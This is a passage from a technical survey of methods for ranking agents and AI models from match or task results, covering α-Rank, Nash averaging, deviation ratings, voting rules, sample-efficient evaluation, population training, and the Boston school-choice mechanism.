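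α-Rank also depends on clones. Suppose we add A′, an exact copy of A, to the four-agent tournament. Like A, it beats B and loses to C and D. A and A′ tie with each other and have equal scores, so the moves between them cancel. At infinite α, balancing the other flows in and out gives:

- A: 2A = B, and the same for A′.
- B: 2B = C + D, because both A and A′ now beat B.
- C: C = A + A′ + D.
- D: 2D = A + A′.

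If A and A′ are both set to 1, then B = 2, C = 3 and D = 1, for a total of 8. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 0.125 for A, A′ and D, 0.25 for B and 0.375 for C. C takes first place from B, although no result between the original four agents has changed.

B loses its lead because two kinds of mutant can now replace it, so the population stays at B half as long. With n copies of A in total, B's score is 2/(3n + 2), which shrinks to zero as n grows, while C's score rises towards one half. With five copies, B ranks below even D, although B always beats D. A developer who wanted C to win could enter extra copies of A, which beats B and loses to C.

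The cause is α-Rank's assumption that every kind of mutant appears equally often. Adding a copy of A doubles the rate at which A's style of play appears. If A and A′ each appeared half as often as the others, their joint score would again be 0.2, and B, C and D would have their original scores. But the analyst would have to know that A′ is a copy, which is hard to tell when two programs play similarly but not identically. The new ranking is reasonable as a description of a population, because people with two versions of A to try will try A's style more often, but it is less reasonable for a leaderboard meant to measure skill.

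With Nash averaging, the copy makes no difference. Any division of A's probability of 1/3 between A and A′ gives an equilibrium, and the one with the greatest entropy gives each of them 1/6. D's average log-odds are still −1.5, and the other four agents have a rating of 0. The methods rank the agents as follows, with total wins determining the Elo order:

| Method | Original four agents | With a copy of A |
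|---|---|---|
| Elo | B = C > A = D | C > B = D > A = A′ |
| α-Rank | B > C > A > D | C > B > A = A′ = D |
| Nash averaging | A = B = C > D | A = A′ = B = C > D |

Marris and colleagues distinguish ratings that measure an agent's payoff from ratings that, like α-Rank's, measure its probability mass. They call a method *clone-invariant* if a copy gets the same rating as the original and no other rating changes. Even the probabilities in a Nash equilibrium fail this test, since copying A reduces its share from 1/3 to 1/6. Nash averaging passes because it rates agents by their payoffs against the equilibrium mix.

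### Adversarial tests and human players

Nash averaging can also compare agents that perform tasks instead of playing each other. One imaginary player picks an agent and the other picks a task that is hard for it. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs under Nash averaging. The researchers concluded that the programs had seemed superior because the test set included too many of the games they were good at.

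Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging lets an adversary choose the test. With eight programs on the same 54 games, it used only four games and gave a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human and a program that moved at random, the tie included different agents, and only one of the original four games was still used. The method also needs scores on a common scale. With raw Atari scores, the equilibrium would put all its weight on a skiing game whose scores are large negative numbers.

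The same pattern appeared in AgentBench, a 2023 test of 25 language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 was best on every task except web shopping, but Nash averaging gave that task 86.5% of the weight, so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for first place.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Nash averaging does not let users choose the mix of tasks, though they may have good reasons to prefer a different one, and its adversarial approach does not suit every purpose.

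### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. Scores need not be comparable across tasks, so the method is ordinal in the same sense as the ordinal games of Cruz and Simaan. It also discards the size of each difference, as α-Rank does at infinite α.

The choice of voting rule depends on which properties matter most. A *Condorcet winner* is an agent that ranks above each of the others on more tasks than it ranks below them. Elo can miss it. Suppose that over five events C finishes ahead of A three times and ahead of B three times, while A finishes ahead of B four times. C is the Condorcet winner, but A and C each have six pairwise wins, so they get the same Elo rating. Lanctot and colleagues examine three properties:

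- *Condorcet consistency*: the rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.
- *Clone consistency*: adding near-copies of an agent does not change the ranking.
- *Population consistency*: if two separate sets of tasks agree on a winner, the combined set has the same winner.

Simple scoring rules, such as counting first places, have population consistency but neither of the other two properties. Of the nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues compare, only maximal lotteries have all three. Maximal lotteries can give several agents a probability of winning.

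All nine rules ranked the program Rainbow first on the 54 Atari games, even though no two games produced the same ranking of the eight programs. Gemp and colleagues let an adversary choose the games instead of giving each game an equal vote. They gave each program one of four grades on every game and computed an equilibrium from the grades. Rainbow was still the strongest, so an adversary does not always produce a tie when the method uses grades instead of scores.

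Lanctot and colleagues do not want rankings to be invariant to copies of tasks. If an evaluator includes five coding tasks and one translation task, perhaps coding really is more important. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the same repetition as a bias, because nobody can tell in advance which tasks measure the same skill. The results cannot settle this disagreement, which is about whether the evaluator chose the mix of tasks deliberately.

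Voting methods can also be tested on new data, which is rare. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 online games among 52,958 players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. They ranked the players using about 90% of the games and predicted the order of finish in the rest. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each player beats in pairwise comparisons, had significantly lower error than Elo, while Borda's rule, which gives points for each place, had higher error than Elo. They could not include α-Rank or Nash averaging because a full payoff table for seven players would have more than 10³² entries.

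### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging is clone-invariant only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, choosing the equilibrium with the greatest entropy does not work, as *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates with two drivers heading towards each other, who can each swerve or go straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves with probability 11/12. In the other two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The mixed equilibrium has the greatest entropy, about 0.83 bits, while the others have none.

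If both drivers get a second, identical way to go straight, then in an equilibrium where one driver always goes straight, that driver can choose between the copies at random, which adds one bit of entropy. The mixed equilibrium's entropy rises only to about 0.99 bits, because the drivers rarely go straight in it. The method now selects the first kind of equilibrium, so adding a redundant option changes the ratings.

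Marris and colleagues avoid the problem with *deviation ratings*, which use a broader kind of equilibrium. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a coordinator draws a strategy profile from a known probability distribution and each player commits to following their part. The condition is that no player would gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always using one fixed strategy. The average change in payoff from doing so is the strategy's *deviation gain*:

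gain of strategy s for player p = Σ σ(a) × [uₚ(s, a₋ₚ) − uₚ(a)],

where σ(a) is the probability of profile a and the sum runs over all profiles. In equilibrium, all the gains are zero or negative.

There are usually many such equilibria. To choose among them, Marris and colleagues make the largest gain as low as possible. They fix the gains of the strategies that reach this limit, make the largest remaining gain as low as possible, and continue until every strategy's gain is fixed. Each step is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The final gains are the ratings, and they are unique even if several distributions produce them.

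A clone has the same gain as the original under every distribution. The coordinator can split a strategy's probability between its copies, but this allows no new combination of gains, so adding a clone leaves all the ratings unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant, so they rank the agents in the four-agent tournament in the same order as Nash averaging, with or without the copy of A.

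Deviation ratings still have the problem of units, as Battle of the Sexes shows. With the original payoffs (3 and 2 at the opera, 2 and 3 at the movies), the best distribution is a coin flip between the two meetings, which gives each player 2.5 on average. Player 2 would get 1.5 by always going to the movies and 1 by always going to the opera, so these strategies are rated −1 and −1.5.

If we multiply player 1's payoffs by ten, player 1 would lose so much by deviating that only player 2's gains from deviating limit the choice of distribution. The best distribution now chooses the opera with probability 3/5, and both of player 2's strategies have a rating of −1.2. Changing player 1's units has turned player 2's preference for the movies into a tie. The method compares gains across players when it looks for the largest one, much as α-Rank compares losses.

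Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 data from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. In their three-player game, two players each pick a model and the third picks a task. Each model player's payoff is its model's score minus the other model's score, and the task player's payoff is the absolute difference, so the task player looks for tasks that separate the models. Four models with different strengths tied for first place. GPT-4o was good at the word puzzle Connections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at generating code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarizing. The fourth was Llama 3.1 405B. Elo and simple averages gave nearly the same ranking as each other, without such a tie.

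A simulation also tested whether the ratings help to improve agents. It started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the worst-rated quarter with new random policies. Both deviation ratings and simple averages brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum. The test measured success by distance from equilibrium, which favours deviation ratings because they are built on equilibria.

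### α-Rank in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use α-Rank, often together with other methods. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to a game in which agents colour a graph together over many steps, with some chance involved. The strategies are styles of play, and deep reinforcement learning produces a policy for each style. α-Rank then ranks combinations of styles by the results of simulated games. The ranking is meant to help an agent choose a style when its partners' policies developed independently. Because α-Rank ranks whole combinations, a style's value depends on the partner.

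*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) ranks language-model agents from tournament results using both α-Rank and a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical relative of Elo, modified to allow for draws. If α-Rank spreads its weight over several agents, that is evidence of cycles or specialized niches. The study recomputes the scores on random resamples of the matches and does not rank one agent above another if their score ranges overlap substantially.

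*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied persuasion between language models. A sender describes something, such as a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and may exaggerate or leave things out. A receiver can check a few of the claims, at a cost, before estimating the truth. Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 episodes in each of two settings.

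With 12 attributes to describe, the only stable pairing was Kimi K2 Thinking as the sender and Gemini 3 Flash as the receiver, each the best reply to the other. With 24 attributes, no pairing was stable. The best replies cycled between two senders, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking, and two receivers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and α-Rank confirmed the cycle. Mahmud and colleagues also found that good senders tended to be poor receivers. Grok and GPT-5 mini top their overall Bradley–Terry leaderboard because both did fairly well in each role. The leaderboard cannot show that the best choice of model depends on the opponent.

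Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent use of α-Rank in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They had a language model write search algorithms for playing games and compared the results with 15 established algorithms on more than 400 games. They chose α-Rank over Elo because the algorithms can beat each other in cycles, and they did not average scores because the games use different scales. α-Rank ordered the 16 algorithms within each game. A voting method called Soft Condorcet Optimization then combined these orders into overall ratings, counting each one as a ballot.

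The new algorithms ranked above PUCT, the search method behind AlphaZero, in an average of 65% of the 50 games used for training and 70% of 360 newly generated games. On 17 games where the algorithms used trained neural networks, the average was 53%, too close to half to show a difference. The ballots make games with different payoff scales comparable, but clones can still affect α-Rank's ranking within each ballot. For example, two of the 15 established algorithms are versions of the same adaptive method, and an algorithm that beats one may well beat the other.

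Elo is still used despite its known faults. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 37 language models at a word-association game with Elo scores and 95% confidence intervals. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads with 544, but its interval (509 to 580) overlaps with that of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 515. Eight of the top 22 models are versions of Gemini. If some of these versions play alike, Elo still counts them as separate opponents, so the ratings of all the other models depend on how many of them took part.

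## Match tables with missing entries: sampling, scale and training

A small error in a measured win rate changes an Elo rating only slightly. α-Rank at infinite α uses only the direction of each payoff difference, so an error has no effect unless it reverses a direction, in which case it can change the whole ranking. Such errors are a practical concern because analysts estimate win rates from a limited number of matches. Li and colleagues, for example, used OpenSpiel's infinite-α version to rank their 16 game-playing algorithms.

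### How many games a close match needs

Suppose one agent beats another 51% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed win rate after n independent games differs from the true rate by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Telling 51% from 50% requires t = 0.01, and the bound falls to 5% at n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 games. A 55% win rate requires only about 740, because the number of games is proportional to the inverse square of the margin over 50%.

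With far fewer games, the weaker agent often comes out ahead. An agent that wins 49% of its games against an opponent will lead after 1,000 games about a quarter of the time. If three agents form a cycle in which each beats the next 55% of the time, reversing one result in the estimates changes the scores from 1/3 each to 1 for a single agent. With 100 games per pair, at least one of the three results is reversed about 35% of the time.

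A finite α makes the ranking less sensitive, but then the scores depend on the size of the payoffs. Rowland and colleagues found that the number of games needed rises with α, and that reasonably accurate scores for simulated soccer and Kuhn poker took on the order of 1,000 games per profile. They also proved a general bound for finite α, but it is far too loose to plan with, since it contains a factor of about 10²² for a game with only ten profiles.

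### Playing until every arrow is settled

Their bound for infinite α is more useful. Both payoffs in a comparison are usually estimates, so each must be accurate to within half the gap between them, which quadruples the number of games. All the comparisons must also be right at once, which adds a logarithmic factor. For ten soccer agents whose closest comparison is between win rates of 50% and 51%, the bound is about 180,000 games for each of the 100 profiles.

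That figure gives every profile as many games as the closest comparison requires, and the analyst has to know the smallest gap in advance. Rowland and colleagues avoid both problems with an algorithm called ResponseGraphUCB:

1. List every comparison that determines an arrow of the preference graph.
2. Choose a profile from an unsettled comparison and play one game with it.
3. Update the profile's average payoffs and their confidence intervals.
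4. Remove a comparison from the list when its two intervals no longer overlap, and stop when the list is empty.

With suitable confidence levels, the whole graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the analyst's chosen error tolerance. The number of games needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest gap between payoffs. If two payoffs are equal, no algorithm of this kind is guaranteed to stop.

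Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm by drawing winners at random from known win rates, which let them count the wrong arrows. The soccer game has 900 comparisons, because each of two players has 45 pairs of agents to compare against each of ten opponents. With strict confidence intervals, the algorithm used all 100,000 games it was allowed. Requiring more certainty produced more wrong arrows. The variants that settle one comparison before starting another used most of the games on a few close comparisons and very few on the rest. In randomly generated games, the algorithm needed about a tenth as many games with looser intervals and still made few errors.

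When the budget runs out, the analyst can still calculate a range for each score. In a Markov chain, a state's share of time is one divided by the average number of steps between visits. A profile therefore gets its highest possible score when the undecided arrows are set so that the walk returns to it as quickly as possible, and its lowest when they are set so that the walk returns as slowly as possible. Some choices of arrows don't correspond to any possible payoff table, and checking for this would make the problem very hard in general. Rowland and colleagues proved that skipping the check doesn't change the answer, which leaves a shortest-path problem that standard methods solve. If all three results in the cycle above are undecided, each agent's score can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

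### Choosing the matches that matter

ResponseGraphUCB tries to determine the direction of every arrow, including those that cannot affect the scores. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* gives an example with three good agents and five bad ones. The good agents beat each other in a cycle 55% of the time and always beat the bad ones, and the bad ones are equally matched. Of the 28 pairings, only the three between good agents are both close and relevant to the scores. ResponseGraphUCB wastes much of its sampling on the ten ties between bad agents, which it can never resolve.

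The alternative is to play the match whose result is likely to reveal most about the ranking. The method keeps a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. Each table has an α-Rank, so this also gives a distribution over rankings. For each possible match, the method simulates several results. For each result, it updates a copy of the distribution over tables, draws many tables from it and measures how uncertain the ranking still is. It then plays the match that leaves the least uncertainty on average.

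In the eight-agent game, this method concentrated on the three relevant pairings and clearly outperformed ResponseGraphUCB. It had little advantage in the smaller game with two good agents and two bad ones. The distribution over tables can also include prior knowledge, for example that the two win rates in a pairing add up to one. The proof that the method finds the right ranking covers only the version that plans all the matches together, which takes too much computation. The practical version plans one match at a time.

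With four agents, even the practical version needs 80,000 α-Rank calculations to choose one match (16 possible matches × 10 imagined results × 500 sampled tables). That is worthwhile only if the matches are slow, such as a 40-minute game of chess between programs or a two-hour match of the team video game Dota 2. A variant that needs less computation plays the match expected to shift the distribution over rankings the most, and it did about as well.

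The same idea applies to rankings by task. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) defines a test in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses a task and some agents, receives their scores and reports a ranking. The test compares this ranking with the true one. Soft Condorcet Optimization, the voting method that Li and colleagues used, did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on real results from Atari games.

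### Filling in the matches nobody played

One can also leave most of the table empty and calculate the missing entries. Suppose each agent has a single skill level and its payoff against another agent is the difference between their levels. The skill levels of 1,000 agents then determine all million entries in their table. Such a table has a *rank* of 2, meaning that its rows are all combinations of two independent patterns. Copies of an agent distort α-Rank's scores, but they make the missing entries easier to calculate, because a copy's row repeats the original's and adds nothing to the rank.

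In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) choose pairings at random, fill in the rest of the table with a standard algorithm and compute α-Rank from the result. They prove that for n agents and a table of rank r, the number of entries needed grows like n × r × log n instead of n². If the measured payoffs are exact, the method recovers the exact scores with high probability. If they are noisy, each chosen pairing has to be played many times.

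In their tests with exact payoffs, Du and colleagues needed 60% to 80% fewer entries. But many real tables do not have a low rank. A table of 1,001 strategies for Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, has rank 50. A table of 888 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, has rank 888, the maximum. The guarantee is useless at that rank because n × n × log n is more than the whole table. Du and colleagues used a rank-32 approximation for AlphaStar anyway. Such an approximation keeps the large patterns but loses small differences, so it could reverse close results, and α-Rank at high α is most sensitive to those.

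### The cost of many players

Even with a complete table, the calculation can be slow. If N players have k strategies each, there are k^N profiles, and α-Rank has to balance the flows between all of them. Pieroth and Bichler measured the time for one α-Rank distribution in games with five players:

| Strategies per player | Profiles | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 243 | 0.59 |
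| 4 | 1,024 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 43 |
| 6 | 7,776 | 397 |

From the fourth row to the fifth, the number of profiles grows by a factor of 2.5 and the time by a factor of nine. If that trend continued, adding a sixth player with six strategies would increase the time from under seven minutes to about nine hours. An analyst who is uncertain about the players' utilities has to repeat the calculation for many utility functions, although these calculations can run in parallel on separate computers.

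Omidshafiei and colleagues described α-Rank as tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of profiles. In *αα-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) object that running time should be measured against the N × k strategies an analyst starts with, and that the number of profiles grows exponentially with N. They argue that measuring against the number of profiles would also make the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) easy, because one could list every route and pick the shortest in time proportional to the length of the list.

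The objection is correct for games with many players, but it applies to any method that needs a full payoff table. Solution concepts can fairly be compared with the table taken as given, and α-Rank does well by this standard. There is no known polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium, even in two-player games with every payoff given. Hakim and colleagues show that the sink components can be found in time proportional to the size of the table, but that the problem is intractable for several kinds of games described by rules instead of a table.

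Yang and colleagues also conjecture that finding the top-ranked profile is NP-hard, which would mean that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. They suspect this because checking a proposed answer seems to require solving the whole problem. That does not prove NP-hardness, which would require showing that a fast algorithm for α-Rank would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

They estimate that building the transition matrix for 20 players with eight strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars, but their own formula gives about $72,000. It counts 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, and they assume a graphics card that performs 5.6 trillion operations a second and costs $0.90 an hour. Memory is a harder limit, because the matrix's 1.6 × 10²⁰ nonzero entries would take up about 650 million terabytes at four bytes each.

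αα-Rank avoids storing the transition matrix. It starts with guessed scores, then repeatedly picks a profile at random, calculates how far the flows in and out of it are from balancing, and adjusts the scores to reduce the error. Each step needs only the payoffs for that profile and for the profiles that differ from it in one player's strategy. With 20 players and eight strategies each, there are 140 such profiles.

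A second technique, the double oracle, reduces the number of profiles. Each player starts with a few strategies. The method finds the top-ranked profile in this small game, adds each player's best reply to it and repeats until it has nothing new to add. It is not guaranteed to find the top profile of the full game, so Yang and colleagues run it from several starting points.

On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, αα-Rank was about 1,000 times faster than OpenSpiel's implementation and used half as much memory, though its answer is approximate. Yang and colleagues also tested their method on five simulated cars with five driving styles each, and it correctly ranked the profile of five rational drivers first. The largest test was a physics model of 25 magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, which gives about 33 million profiles. As the temperature rose, the top-ranked profiles changed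 from ordered to disordered, as in standard simulations. The car and spin tests checked only the top profile, so they do not show whether the other scores were accurate.

### Training agents against a ranked population

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) uses α-Rank to decide which opponents a new agent should train against. It builds on Policy-Space Response Oracles, a method that starts with random agents and repeats three steps. The method plays all the match-ups between the current agents, uses a solution concept to weight each agent, and trains a new agent against opponents drawn with those weights. The weights usually come from a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute with more than two players.

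The new agent is normally a *best response*, meaning that it maximizes its average payoff against the weighted opponents. Muller and colleagues show that this can fail with α-Rank. Their example is a symmetric zero-sum game with five strategies. With numbers in place of their symbols and two strategies relabelled, the row player's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | −1 | −10 | −0.1 |
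| B | −100 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | 1 | −10 | 0 | 10 | −0.1 |
| D | 10 | −1 | −10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everything else by a small margin, so it is the only member of the sink component and has an α-Rank score of 1. Suppose training starts with A alone. The best response to A is D, which wins 10, so α-Rank puts all the weight on D. The best response to D is C, which beats both A and D and so gets all the weight. The best response to C is B.

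The population now contains A, B, C and D, which beat each other in the same pattern as the four-agent tournament. α-Rank therefore gives them scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper reports different scores, which do not balance the flows, but its conclusion is the same. Against this mix, A earns 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 38.7 on average, while X earns 0.1. The best response is A, which is already in the population, so training stops without finding X.

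α-Rank ignores the size of a win, but the best-response step depends on it, so A's one huge win outweighs its two losses. Muller and colleagues replace the best response with a *preference-based best response*, which maximizes the chance of beating an opponent drawn with the α-Rank weights. This chance is 0.4 for A and B, 0.3 for C, 0.2 for D and 1 for X, so training adds X. The chance is also proportional to how often the population would move to the new strategy in α-Rank's random walk. The calculation needs only the direction of each preference, so at infinite α the whole training loop is ordinal.

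In games with separate populations, each player's new strategy is the one most likely to improve that player's payoff if they switch to it at a profile drawn with the α-Rank weights. If the current population's preference graph has several sink components, each player gets a new strategy for each component, which keeps the population diverse.

For symmetric two-player games without ties, Muller and colleagues proved that training with this rule always reaches the sink component. Every two strategies have an arrow between them, so each member of the sink component beats everything outside it. While the population contains no member of the sink component, any member would score 1, and every existing agent scores less because none beats every agent with positive weight. Training may still stop after finding only part of the sink component. If the game is also zero-sum, the sink component contains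 all the strategies of at least one Nash equilibrium.

With more players, the rule can stop too early. In one three-player example, reaching the sink component requires adding a strategy that scores lower than one already in the population, so training never adds it. If each new strategy must be absent from the population and improve on at least one weighted profile, training finds at least one whole sink component.

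Muller and colleagues also tested the rule without this requirement on a million random games of each size. The largest games had five players with 30 strategies each, or over 24 million profiles. They measured the share of profiles in the trained population's sink components that also belonged to sink components of the full game. This share was usually above 95% or below 5%, and the preference-based rule did better than ordinary best responses at every size.

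In large games, new agents have to come from reinforcement learning, which normally maximizes the average payoff. When two players can only win or lose, this also maximizes the chance of winning, so ordinary training works. The two goals can differ in games like poker, where some wins are much larger than others.

Muller and colleagues nevertheless used ordinary best responses in their two-player poker experiments, so these tested only how α-Rank weights opponents. They measured the players' total possible gain from switching to their best responses, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In two-player Kuhn poker, this gain shrank about as fast with α-Rank weights as with exact Nash weights, and more slowly when all opponents had equal weight. In three-player Leduc poker, where exact Nash weights were too hard to compute, it shrank fastest with α-Rank weights.

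## School choice in the Boston mechanism: when utilities are known only as probabilities

Playing more matches makes a win rate more accurate, but there is no similar way to measure how much more a student likes one school than another. A school district usually knows how its students rank the schools and has at most a rough idea of how strong their preferences are. If places depend on a lottery, the ranking doesn't determine which application is best, so the analyst cannot draw the preference graph. Pieroth and Bichler therefore treat the utilities as random. They first apply their method to the Hawk-Dove game.

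### Hawk-Dove with two types of player

Suppose each player in Hawk-Dove has one of two sets of utilities, both of which rank winning the resource above getting nothing, and getting nothing above losing a fight. A *bold* player has utilities of 4, 0 and −2 for these outcomes and always does best as a Hawk. A *cautious* player has utilities of 2, 0 and −4, so a fight is worth −1 on average. This player does better as a Dove against a Hawk and as a Hawk against a Dove.

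If each player is bold with probability p, independently of the other, there are four possible games:

| Row player | Column player | Probability | α-Rank at infinite α |
|---|---|---|---|
| bold | bold | p² | (Hawk, Hawk) |
| bold | cautious | p(1 − p) | (Hawk, Dove) |
| cautious | bold | p(1 − p) | (Dove, Hawk) |
| cautious | cautious | (1 − p)² | half (Hawk, Dove), half (Dove, Hawk) |

The *α-Rank-collection* is the average of the α-Rank distributions of the possible games, weighted by how likely each game is. Here the weight is p² on (Hawk, Hawk) and zero on (Dove, Dove). (Hawk, Dove) and (Dove, Hawk) each have weight p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 = (1 − p²)/2.

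At p = 0.98, both players are almost certainly bold, but the collection still gives about 4% to outcomes where at least one retreats. When p is below about 0.71, these outcomes are more common than a fight.

Two types per player make only four games, so the average is exact. With a continuous range of utilities, Pieroth and Bichler estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw a utility function for every player from the assumed distribution.
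2. Calculate each player's payoff at every profile.
3. Compute the α-Rank distribution at the largest α that the computer can handle.
4. Repeat many times and average the distributions.

Although α-Rank's limit can jump, the average changes gradually when the assumed distribution shifts, as long as that distribution is itself smooth.

### What the players know about each other

The usual tool for uncertain utilities is the *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Each player has a randomly drawn type, which here is a utility function. Players learn their own type but know only the probabilities of the others' types. In a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, each type of each player chooses an action with the highest expected utility, given what the other players' types would do.

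In Hawk-Dove, bold players always choose Hawk. A cautious player who faces a Hawk with probability h gets an average of 2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h from Hawk and 1 − h from Dove, so Dove is better if h is above 1/2. If p is above 1/2, bold opponents alone are enough to push h above 1/2. Bold players therefore choose Hawk and cautious ones choose Dove. At p = 0.75, the two methods give these shares:

| Outcome | α-Rank-collection | Bayes-Nash equilibrium |
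|---|---|---|
| (Hawk, Hawk) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| (Hawk, Dove) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| (Dove, Hawk) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| (Dove, Dove) | 0 | 0.06 |

The methods differ only when two cautious players meet. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, both retreat because each thinks the other is probably bold. In the α-Rank-collection, one of them switches to Hawk after finding that the other retreats.

If p is below 1/2, there are three Bayes-Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player always chooses Hawk and the other does so only when bold. In the third, cautious players randomize so that each player chooses Hawk half the time. At p = 0.25, (Hawk, Hawk) has probability 1/4 in all three equilibria and 1/16 in the α-Rank-collection.

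One could also apply α-Rank to the Bayesian game itself. A strategy would then be a plan such as "Hawk if bold, Dove if cautious", with its payoff averaged over both players' types. For p above 1/2, improving moves lead from every pair of plans to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, so α-Rank would give that equilibrium all the weight, and two cautious players would both retreat. The disagreement is therefore about how much players can learn about each other's utilities, and would remain even if everyone used α-Rank.

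### Two rules for assigning school places

Boston used to assign school places by a rule meant to give students their first choice. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues explain in *The Boston Public School Match* that a student who missed her first choice could find her later choices already filled by students who had ranked them first.

The *Boston mechanism* works in rounds. All students apply to their first choice, and each school accepts the applicants with the highest priority until it is full, using a lottery to break ties. These acceptances are final. Students without a place then apply to their second choice, which can take them only if it has seats left, and so on down the list.

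*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, differs from the Boston mechanism only in that acceptances are provisional until the end. A school that receives new applications compares them with the students it is holding and keeps those with the highest priority. Students lose nothing by applying to their favorite school first, because if rejected they can still displace lower-priority students elsewhere, and a truthful list always does at least as well as any other.

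Boston replaced its old rule with deferred acceptance. Its former superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that the change would reduce the harm to "parents who do not strategize or do not strategize well."

Pieroth and Bichler analyze both rules with an example from a laboratory experiment by Featherstone and Niederle (2016), *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*. Three schools have four seats in total, two at Gold and one each at Silver and Bronze. Five students apply, so one gets no place. All five prefer Gold to Silver to Bronze to no place. Three students, called Tops, have priority over the other two, called Averages, at every school. Lotteries decide between students in the same group.

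Each student can submit six different rankings, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776 strategy profiles. Under deferred acceptance, a Top who ranks the schools truthfully gets Gold with probability 2/3 and Silver with probability 1/3. The Averages can get Bronze at best, and the order of their lists makes no difference. The 36 profiles in which the Tops are truthful are therefore equilibria for every utility function consistent with the students' ordinal preferences. Pieroth and Bichler found that α-Rank assigns each of these profiles a probability of 1/36, whatever the utility of Silver.

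### When Silver is worth a gamble

Under the Boston mechanism, the Averages have no chance at Gold while all three Tops apply there. But they can take Silver by ranking it first, because it will be full by the time a Top applies in the second round. The Top who misses Gold should therefore rank Bronze second, to get a seat there before the remaining Average does.

This gives four equilibria. All Tops rank Gold first and Bronze second, and each Average ranks Silver first, followed by Gold and Bronze in either order. Pieroth and Bichler's text mistakenly names Silver as the Tops' second choice, but their table of results and Featherstone and Niederle's proof both have Bronze.

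These equilibria depend on how much the students like each school. Suppose Gold is worth 100, Bronze 25 and no place 0. A Top who follows the equilibrium gets an average of

2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 25 = 75.

A Top who ranks Silver first is certain to get it, because Tops have priority over Averages. If Silver is worth less than 75, gambling on Gold is better. An Average who ranks Silver first has a 50% chance of getting it, while one who ranks Bronze first is certain to get Bronze, so ranking Silver first is better only if Silver is worth more than 50.

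If Silver is worth more than 75, the steps of Featherstone and Niederle's proof imply that the game has no pure equilibrium. Suppose it is worth 80:

1. One Top ranks Silver first and gets it for certain, which is better than a gamble worth 75.
2. The Averages can no longer get Silver, so they start ranking Bronze first.
3. Nobody else now applies to Silver in the first round, so the Top can rank Gold first and Silver second. This is worth 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 80, or about 93.
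4. Silver has become available in the first round again, so the Averages go back to ranking it first. The Top who ranks Silver second now comes too late for it, and the cycle can start again.

α-Rank's results change abruptly at this point. When Silver is worth 70 to every student, the four equilibria have about 97% of the weight. Their share falls slightly as Silver's value rises, drops sharply around 75 and is zero above it.

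The share is below 100% partly because some of the equilibria are not strict. If both Averages rank Gold second, the one who misses Silver wastes the second round on Gold. A Top who misses Gold can then waste that round on Silver and still beat the Average to Bronze in the third. The Top does no worse by ranking truthfully in this case, so the populations sometimes drift away from the equilibrium.

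### Uncertainty around the same averages

Pieroth and Bichler then let the values vary between students. They draw each student's values from normal distributions with means of 100 for Gold, 70 for Silver and 25 for Bronze, and standard deviations of 6, 3 and 2, discarding draws that violate the ranking. They compute α-Rank for 1,000 such games, which would take a single computer four and a half days at their measured speed.

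The four equilibria now get only about 60% of the weight, although they would get nearly all of it if every student had the average values. Most of this drop follows from simple probability. For a single Top, the gamble on Gold is worth 5 more than Silver on average, and the standard deviation of this difference is

√((2/3 × 6)² + (1/3 × 2)² + 3²) ≈ 5.04.

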